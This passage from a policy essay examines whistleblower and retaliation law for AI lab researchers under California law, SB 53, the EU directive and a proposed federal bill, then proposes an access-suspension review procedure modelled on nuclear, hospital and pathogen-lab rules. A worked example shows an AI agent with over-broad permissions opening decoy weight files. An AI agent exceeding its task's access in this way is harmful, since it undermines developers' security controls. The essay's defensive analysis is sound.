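OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in 2024, when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the two were fired for allegedly leaking information, but not what they were accused of leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

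Aschenbrenner says HR gave him an official warning for sharing his memo about Chinese espionage with the board. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts his claim that OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. He says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI has said that his raising security concerns did not lead to his departure.

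In both cases OpenAI investigated a leak, and the dismissed researchers had shared safety work with outsiders. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says he got a specific explanation, which included a report to the board. If his account is accurate, it is much stronger evidence of retaliation than anything public about the 2026 dismissals. But two disputed cases two years apart don't establish a pattern, especially when the public hasn't seen the evidence in either.

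### How courts test for pretext

An employer rarely admits to retaliation, so courts usually infer it from timing, documents and how the employer treated other people. In many federal employment cases judges use a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. The employee presents facts that suggest an unlawful motive, such as a complaint followed closely by a dismissal.
2. The employer gives a lawful reason and some evidence for it.
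3. The employee proves that this reason is a pretext, meaning an excuse that hides the real one.

At the third step, it helps the employee if the employer has changed its explanation, or if colleagues broke the same rule and kept their jobs. But the employee may struggle if the employer's reason is partly true. Someone who complained about safety and also mishandled a file can lose their job for both reasons.

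California's test for whistleblowers, in section 1102.6 of its Labor Code, handles mixed motives better. The employee must prove that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report, for legitimate, independent reasons.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint company dismissed a sales manager who had reported his supervisor for telling him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours. The company said it dismissed him for poor performance. California's Supreme Court held that judges must use the Labor Code's test, so he didn't have to prove that the company's explanation was false.

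### Whom California law protects

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in general, while SB 53, a state law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, covers a much smaller group.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any employee | Employees of frontier developers responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A suspected violation of law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers |
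| Whom they can tell | Government agencies, managers with authority over them, and colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over them, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem |

Under either law, the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but doesn't have to be right. Section 1102.5 also protects someone who hasn't made a report but whose employer expects them to. It creates a presumption in the employee's favour, which the employer can rebut, if the employer retaliates within 90 days of a protected act.

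SB 53 was needed because building a dangerous model might not otherwise break any law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve certain conduct, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a violation of the framework even if nobody is in immediate danger.

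SB 53 uses the same two-step test of motive. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform directors at least quarterly. But it doesn't cover contractors, including the data labellers and outside evaluators described earlier. An engineer whose job doesn't involve safety incidents would also have to rely on section 1102.5 and identify a possible violation of law.

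Neither law protects someone for sending information to METR or Redwood, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out about the OpenAI dismissals. Nolan concludes that the researchers probably wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers, which is probably right about anything they sent to outsiders. But Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warnings he gave inside the company, and internal warnings can be protected.

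He would have difficulty showing that a particular warning met the legal definition. A proposal that the whole industry avoid opaque models looks more like policy advocacy than a report of a specific danger. A warning to an executive that the company couldn't adequately monitor a model already running with broad permissions would fit the definition much better. As safety researchers, Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees. Wang's status would depend on her duties as a program manager.

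### A case with two motives

Suppose an evaluation engineer tells the head of safety on 1 June that the company skipped a test its published framework requires. On 12 June a routine scan shows that the engineer had sent 40 internal documents to an outside adviser without permission. On 20 June the company revokes her access and dismisses her. A vice president who took part in the decision had written to a colleague, "At least we won't hear about that test again."

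Her report is protected because the company may have violated SB 53 and she told someone with authority over her, but sending the documents to the adviser is not protected. The message and the gap of only 19 days make it more likely than not that the report contributed to the decision.

The company now has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the report. According to its records, ten other employees had sent out similar documents, and it dismissed six of them and warned four. If those cases are like hers, there is about a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her anyway. The standard has no official percentage, but California courts describe it as requiring a fact to be highly probable, and 60% falls short of that.

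| Test | What has to be proved | Likely winner at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Federal retaliation claim under Title VII | She proves the company wouldn't have dismissed her without the protected act | The company |
| California whistleblower claim | The company proves it is highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway | The engineer |

The first row is only for comparison, because Title VII covers complaints about discrimination, not skipped safety tests. The comparison shows how much the burden of proof can matter when the facts are the same.

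Small changes to the facts could reverse the California result. The company would probably win if it had dismissed all ten of the others, even though the vice president was pleased to see her go. It would probably also win if nobody involved in the decision had known about her report. But if the vice president had ordered the scan because of her report, the company could hardly call its reason independent, even if the scan found a real violation.

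Employers reasonably worry that a thief who expects to be caught will file a safety complaint first and then claim retaliation. An alert dated before the complaint is good evidence against that claim. The company can still cut off the person's access at once, since neither law requires it to wait for an investigation, but it should keep a record of who requested each search, when and why. It should also keep the person who received the complaint out of the decision to dismiss, if someone else can make it.

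### Losing access without losing the job

A company can punish a critic by taking away their access without changing their job title or salary. A researcher who can't use the cluster may have nothing to publish and no results to show at a promotion review.

The leading federal case is *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006). Sheila White operated a forklift at a railway yard in Tennessee. After she complained of sexual harassment, the railway moved her to harder and dirtier track work and later suspended her without pay for 37 days. The Supreme Court held that both acts could be retaliation, because they might well have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining. This was true even though her job classification hadn't changed and the railway later reinstated her with back pay.

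Under this test, the effect on the particular person matters. Losing access to model weights might not bother a lawyer who never opens them, but it could end an interpretability researcher's project. A two-day general freeze on downloads would probably be too minor to count for either.

Under *Muldrow*, described earlier, an employee claiming discrimination needs to show only some harm. The Court kept a higher threshold for retaliation claims. Someone who loses a minor permission because of their national origin may therefore have a claim even if a colleague who loses the same permission for complaining about discrimination does not.

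Both cases interpret Title VII, so neither decides what counts as retaliation under California's whistleblower laws. California courts have generally asked whether the employer's conduct materially affected the terms of the job. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), the state's Supreme Court allowed a series of acts to be considered together. This matters for access because a company could remove a critic from one repository, then a Slack channel, then a project, without any single step seeming serious.

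A week's suspension on full pay, prompted by a real alert and explained in writing, is unlikely to count as retaliation. Several federal appeals courts have held that paid suspension during an investigation isn't serious enough for a discrimination claim, although *Muldrow* has put those decisions in doubt. Three months without access would be much harder to defend as trivial, and removing someone from an investigation they had criticised could count as retaliation sooner. In every case, the employee would still have to link the employer's action to a protected report.

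Access records can help make that connection. Suppose a company removes cluster access from eight of its 200 researchers in a month, and four of the eight are among the ten who had reported a safety problem. If the company had chosen people at random, an average of 0.4 of those ten would have lost access, and the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 5,000. The ten may work on unusually sensitive systems, which would be an innocent explanation, so the next step is to compare them with colleagues who had the same permissions and didn't report anything.

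### Retaliation through a security clearance

Since 2014, a federal statute, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), has prohibited officials from revoking or suspending a security clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure by its holder, for example to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Congress extended the protection to contractors' employees in 2018.

The employee normally has 90 days to appeal within the agency. As in California, the disclosure only has to be a contributing factor. But the agency wins if it shows that it more likely than not would have made the same decision anyway, as it would with the 60% chance in the example above. Reviewers must also give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the security threat. The statute gives the employee no right to sue over the merits of the decision, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's reluctance in *Egan*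 to second-guess clearance decisions.

This protection wouldn't help most AI researchers, who don't need a clearance for their work. If an engineer spoke to Congress and officials retaliated by pressing a company to revoke the engineer's access to an unclassified cluster, the engineer would probably have to bring a First Amendment claim against the officials and a state-law claim against the company.

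### Trade secrets and reports to officials

An employee who reports a safety problem may need to include details that the company considers trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives anyone, including a contractor, immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A company that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements can't recover punitive damages or legal fees if it sues the employee under federal trade secret law.

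But the immunity covers only disclosure for that purpose. It doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the evidence, and it protects people from lawsuits and prosecution under trade secret law but not from dismissal. Section 1102.5 has an exception that lets employers act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and courts may have to decide how far it applies when an employee disclosed the secret only to an official.

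The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee after cameras filmed him leaving its offices with boxes of documents. He said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because it didn't yet know what he had taken or whether he had used it for anything else. A researcher is therefore much safer describing a few relevant records to a lawyer than copying a whole directory. If the company then revokes access, an official can demand the originals, provided the researcher can identify them.

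### Protection in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. A researcher in the EU can report a suspected breach inside the company or directly to the authorities, including through a reporting tool run by the European Commission's AI Office. Unlike SB 53, the directive also covers contractors, job applicants and people who have left the company.

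The EU Whistleblower Directive expressly treats suspension, demotion and a transfer of duties as possible retaliation, so revoking a researcher's access can count even if they keep their job. Once the researcher shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had properly justified reasons for its action. In California, the researcher would first have to prove that the report contributed to the decision.

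Public disclosure gets narrower protection. The researcher normally has to report to the authorities first and wait, usually three months, for appropriate action. They can go public sooner if, for example, they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

A private conversation with an evaluator such as METR isn't in itself a protected report. But the directive lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could appoint an evaluator. Reports that the developer's European staff made through that channel would then have the same protection as reports to a manager. This would also remove some of the uncertainty that the OpenAI researchers complained about.

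In Britain, a worker can claim from the first day of employment if an employer punishes them for a protected disclosure. The researcher from the previous section, with 14 months' service, could bring such a claim without waiting until the qualifying period is shortened in January. Compensation for a whistleblowing dismissal has no cap.

### The federal bill

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill. Congress doesn't appear to have passed either. If neither passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

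The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology. Aschenbrenner says he warned OpenAI's board about a similar problem.

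Under the bill, workers could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer couldn't use an arbitration clause to keep them out of court. Like California's laws, the bill protects reports to officials and to people inside the company who can act on them. A researcher who reported only to an outside evaluator would still be unprotected.

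## Review procedures in other hazardous work, and a procedure for AI developers

An engineer who loses access in retaliation may win compensation years later, but whistleblower law offers no quick way to find out whether a revocation was justified. Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens each have a procedure for deciding this. A person can lose access immediately and ask for a review afterwards.

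### Nuclear plants

Workers at American nuclear plants need "unescorted access" to enter protected areas on their own. The plant's operator, often a private company, grants and withdraws this access under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The rule also covers people who could affect the plant's safety remotely, much as an engineer with remote access to a training cluster could affect a model.

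Staff must report colleagues' worrying behaviour. If an official at the company has reason to believe that someone's trustworthiness or reliability is questionable, the official must withdraw that person's access during the investigation. This threshold is low, similar to the one calculated earlier for a short suspension.

If the company then ends the person's access and this may affect their job, it must tell them the grounds, let them add information and offer an "impartial and independent internal management review". The person's access stays blocked during the review. On written request, the company must promptly hand over its information about the decision, though it can remove private details such as an informant's name.

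The rule sets no deadline for the review. In one case in court records on Justia, the energy company Exelon denied a worker access, dismissed him on 1 March 2005, and told him on 15 April that his internal appeal had failed. A mistaken denial can also keep a worker out of other plants, because none may let them in, even with an escort, until it has screened them from scratch.

Unionised workers may also be able to challenge these decisions through labour arbitration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, accepted from 1991 that arbitrators could review them. After the NRC reworded the rule in 2009, Exelon argued that arbitrators had lost this power, but a federal appeals court disagreed in *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012).

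The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered overriding the court with a new rule but voted three to one in 2019 to drop the idea, according to Morgan Lewis's *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization, Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019). The dissenting commissioner objected that only a plant's operator may grant access, so an arbitrator's order to restore it puts two rules in conflict. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed loosening other parts of the access rule, such as how often companies audit their programmes, but proposed no change to the review procedure.

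### How often reviews reverse a decision

The best figures come from an electrical workers' union and appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019). Over 32 years, 371 people lost their access and their jobs. Of these, 46 went to arbitration and 14 eventually returned to work. The NRC knew of no harm to safety or security from their return.

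Fourteen of 46 is 30%, but this may not be the share of original decisions that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to go to arbitration and the NRC warns that the union's list is incomplete. The figures also cover only outside arbitrators, so they don't measure how often a company's own reviewers reverse its decisions.

The safety record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. Even if each of the 14 returning workers had a 19% chance of causing harm, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them would.

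The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires annual reports to Congress on thefts and releases of pathogens, but not on appeals. The federal standards for hospital hearings don't require hospitals to publish the results of those hearings either. An AI developer that published totals for its own appeals would do more than these laws require.

### Hospitals

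A doctor needs a hospital's permission, called clinical privileges, to treat patients there. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 encourages hospitals to withdraw privileges fairly by making those that meet certain standards immune from most claims for damages, though not from civil rights claims (U.S. Code, *Professional review*).

To earn this immunity, the hospital must reasonably believe that it is promoting good care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, treat the doctor fairly and reasonably believe that the facts justify its decision. The U.S. Code also describes a procedure that automatically counts as fair:

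- The hospital gives written reasons and at least 30 days to request a hearing.
- It schedules the hearing at least 30 days after giving notice of the date, and lists its expected witnesses.
- The doctor can bring a lawyer, present evidence and question witnesses.
- An arbitrator acceptable to both sides hears the case, or the hospital appoints a hearing officer or panel with no one in direct economic competition with the doctor.
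- The doctor receives a written recommendation and a written decision, both with reasons.

A doctor who uses the full 30 days to request a hearing may wait two months for it. Before then, the hospital can suspend the doctor's privileges for up to 14 days while it investigates, without offering a hearing. If waiting might put someone's health in imminent danger, the hospital can suspend privileges immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

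The ban on competitors addresses a real danger. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), an Oregon surgeon turned down a partnership at a local clinic and set up a rival practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in proceedings to end his hospital privileges. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law.

A drawback of the immunity is that a hospital can treat a doctor badly in some respects and owe nothing. Courts presume that the hospital met the standards, so the doctor has to prove otherwise, and a hospital that skips part of the listed procedure may still be protected.

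### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

Scientists who work with pathogens such as the anthrax bacterium need the federal government's approval as well as their employer's. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* limits each approval to three years. The government must revoke approval if the scientist falls into a category barred by law. It may also revoke approval if an intelligence or law enforcement agency reasonably suspects the scientist of terrorism or of being a foreign agent, or if public health and safety require it.

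The scientist can appeal in writing to the Secretary of Health and Human Services within 180 days, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*. In 2005 the limit was 30 days. The rule does not guarantee a hearing or set a deadline for the secretary.

The secretary can rely on evidence the scientist never sees if disclosing it could harm national security or an investigation. If the scientist then sues, a court can order the government to disclose the evidence but let it substitute a summary "to which the person may respond". The summary is a useful idea, but it comes very late, because the scientist may have to lose the appeal and sue before learning what to answer.

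The appeal covers only the government's approval. If a laboratory ends a scientist's access, it must immediately tell the government why, but this rule does not let the scientist appeal the laboratory's decision. An AI researcher whose employer cuts off access is in much the same position.

### What an AI developer can borrow

| | Nuclear plant | Hospital | Pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
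| Trigger | Questionable trustworthiness or reliability | An investigation, or possible imminent danger to health | A barred category, reasonable suspicion or a public safety need |
| Notice | The grounds, and the file on request | Written reasons and a list of witnesses | Prompt notice of a denial, but secret evidence can stay secret |
| Deadline | None for the review | 14 days for a suspension without a hearing, unless there is imminent danger | 180 days to appeal, none for the decision |
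| Who decides | An impartial manager, and sometimes an arbitrator | The hospital, after a hearing before someone who isn't a competitor | The health secretary |
| Remedy | Access restored | Privileges restored, or damages if the hospital has no immunity | Approval restored, or a lawsuit |

The nuclear system is the closest match for AI developers, because a private company both suspends people and reviews its own decisions. It also shows that a company can disclose most of a file while protecting an informant. But the NRC can inspect a plant and penalise it for having no review procedure, and no licensing body does this for AI developers.

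State law could partly fill that gap. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but, as Delaney and colleagues point out, set no minimum standard for those frameworks. A company that put a review procedure in its framework might therefore be legally bound to follow it, although neither law would require the company to include one.

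Developers shouldn't copy the nuclear industry's practice of sharing access denials. Without a regulator to correct mistakes, a shared list could end someone's career over one company's unproven suspicion.

A legislature could adapt a useful incentive from hospital reviews by limiting damages for AI developers that give suspended staff a prompt and fair review. The limit should not apply to claims of retaliation or discrimination. Otherwise, a company could protect a dishonest decision by following the procedure correctly. The hospital timetable would be much too slow for a researcher whose project may be over in two months.

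The pathogen system handles secret evidence best, but it depends on government intelligence that companies don't have. This may change. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists personnel vetting for sensitive AI access among the areas where governments and companies need to cooperate. If the government starts approving individual AI researchers, it should give them a summary of the evidence with the first decision, not after a lawsuit.

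### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a proposal, not a legal standard. It combines parts of these three systems with the security and employment practices described earlier. It would apply to employees, contractors and embedded evaluators, and all time limits would run from the suspension.

| Step | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Immediately | One authorised person cuts access, and pay continues |
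| Check | 1 working day | A second manager asks whether a narrower restriction would be enough |
| Explain | 2 working days | The company gives written reasons and a summary of any secret evidence |
| Reply | 5 working days | The person answers in writing or at a meeting, with a companion if they want one |
| Decide | 10 working days | An independent reviewer gives a written decision |
| Act | 11 working days | The company restores, limits or revokes access |

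The reviewer can extend the timetable once, by up to ten working days, if either side needs more time. If the company misses a deadline, it pays the suspended person a fixed sum for each day of delay, but their access stays off.

The reviewer sees all the evidence, including any the company keeps secret from the suspended person. The suspended person gets a summary detailed enough for an innocent person to answer. It usually has to include what they are accused of doing and when, but it can leave out how the company noticed. If the company won't provide such a summary, the reviewer can't use the secret evidence to find misconduct.

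**The reviewer** must be outside the suspended person's reporting line and the security team, and must have no stake in the result. The hospital rule excludes economic competitors. An AI company should also exclude anyone competing with the suspended person for a promotion or computing time, and anyone whose work the suspended person has criticised.

The reviewer decides what probably happened and whether a narrower restriction would deal with the risk. If the person more likely than not committed a serious breach, the company can revoke their access. Dismissal is a separate decision and needs stronger evidence. If the facts remain unclear, the company can withhold the person's access to raw weights for three months, without cutting their pay or making a finding of misconduct, then review the case again.

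The company also needs to decide who has the final say, which the nuclear industry left unclear. The reviewer's findings should be binding, but the head of security should be able to refuse to restore access to weights by giving the board written reasons. This prevents an outsider from restoring anyone's access to the weights against the company's judgment. After a refusal, the company would have to give the person who lost access other work at the same grade or an agreed payment, which would discourage it from ignoring the reviewer.

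**Safety concerns.** Throughout the suspension, the person must be able to report a danger to a named board member without using a company account, and remains free to contact the authorities. Any concern they have already raised should pass to a colleague who can pursue it. Otherwise the suspension could prevent the concern from being addressed, even if nobody intended that.

### One suspension, day by day

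Suppose that at 9:40 on a Monday evening, someone uses a researcher's credentials to open a decoy weights file like those described above. Two weeks earlier, the researcher had complained that the company skipped a safety test.

At 9:52 on Monday, the security officer on duty suspends the researcher, pauses her AI agents and compute jobs, and phones her. She keeps her full pay.

On Tuesday, a second manager confirms the suspension, since a narrower restriction wouldn't be safe if she is trying to copy weights. The company assigns the next reviewer on its list, a retired engineer from another industry. It also excludes the director she complained about from the case and asks a colleague to follow up on the skipped test.

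On Wednesday, the company drafts a letter accusing her of "unusual access to sensitive material". The reviewer rejects it because nobody could answer such a vague charge. The company rewrites the letter to say that at 9:40 p.m. on Monday her credentials were used to open a restricted checkpoint outside her project and read 30 megabytes, but doesn't mention that the checkpoint was a decoy.

On Thursday, she replies that at 9:15 she told an agent to look for duplicate checkpoints and then went home. She can't prove this because the agent's instructions and logs are on systems she can no longer use, so she asks the reviewer to get them.

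On Friday, an investigator finds that the agent opened 200 checkpoints, including the decoy, in alphabetical order and read the first 30 megabytes of each, 6 gigabytes in total.

The following Monday, the reviewer meets her and asks whether she could have used the agent as cover. The investigator has checked the protected network logs and found that none of the data left the cluster. Her written instructions to the agent also match her account.

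On Tuesday, the reviewer clears her and notes that the agent had far broader permissions than its task required. The company would have missed this useful security finding if it had simply dismissed her.

On Wednesday, two people approve her renewed access to the weights, and security issues new credentials. Security also replaces the decoy file, because she could work out from the letter which file had set off the alarm.

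She has lost six working days. Without the agent's logs, her explanation would have sounded like an excuse. A right to reply therefore does little to protect a suspended person unless someone also has a duty to look for evidence in that person's favour.

The same steps would have worked if she had been guilty. If she had instructed the agent to compress a checkpoint and upload it, the reviewer would have found those instructions on Friday, and she would have had no access in the meantime.

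### Warning spies and slowing security

A written explanation can help a spy, but a spy who has lost access already knows that something is wrong. If the company wants to watch a suspect in secret, as OpenAI did after finding the recorder, it can do so before suspending them, since the timetable starts only at suspension. If police ask for more time after that, the reviewer can allow a short delay in giving reasons.

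A foreign intelligence service with several people inside a company could compare the summaries they receive and learn which actions raise alarms. Leaving out the method of detection reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Sometimes no useful summary is possible, for example when the only evidence came from one informant whom any detail would identify. The company should then move the person under suspicion to other work, without accusing them of anything.

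The procedure doesn't slow the suspension, because every other step comes later. If each case takes 30 hours of staff time, 20 cases a year take 600 hours, or about a third of one full-time job. But a security officer might hesitate to suspend access for fear of the paperwork and an embarrassing reversal. Other staff should therefore handle the review, and managers shouldn't treat a reversal as a mistake by the officer.

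### Small firms

In a company of 30 people, everyone may report to the founder, so nobody inside is independent. Few companies that small train frontier models, but some evaluators and data vendors with access to those models are small. Some organisations that hold radioactive material but don't run power plants must also have a procedure for reviewing a denial of access, according to federal regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

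Small firms could share reviewers. If 20 firms had two cases a year each, at $5,000 a case, the pool would cost $200,000 a year, or $10,000 per firm. The NRC's rule for its own security clearances, reproduced by FindLaw, bars its employees from sitting on a panel that reviews a colleague's case. AI firms could adopt that rule, but they shouldn't use one another's current staff, who might learn a competitor's secrets. Retired engineers and lawyers would be safer choices.

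### Who picks the reviewer

The objection that a company will pick a friendly reviewer is harder to answer. According to an opinion in the Exelon case on Justia, the NRC doesn't review companies' individual access decisions, so a worker without an arbitrator may have only the company's word that its review was impartial. In a 2016 letter to the NRC, IBEW Local 1289, a union branch with members at a New Jersey plant, complained that Exelon rarely gave a full and clear explanation for revoking access or rejecting an appeal. The union had an interest in the dispute, but its complaint is plausible because the rule requires an explanation of the original decision but doesn't expressly require one for the result of the review.

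Staff and management can make it harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer by agreeing on a panel in advance and assigning cases to its members in rotation. They can appoint members for fixed terms so that nobody loses the work by ruling against the company. If the company suspends an outside evaluator, the evaluator's organisation should also approve the reviewer.

Published totals would let outsiders check the results. Suppose 30% of the people whose cases reach a reviewer are innocent. A reviewer who recognised all of them would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance (0.7²⁰) of upholding 20 suspensions in a row, so such a run would be strong evidence that something was wrong. At a firm with two cases, the same reviewer would uphold both 49% of the time, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from the totals. A shared panel could solve this by publishing combined figures for all its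 firms.

Even a well-chosen reviewer depends on the company for evidence. The procedure should therefore never require anyone to give up the right to sue or complain to a regulator, who can demand records the company would rather not show.
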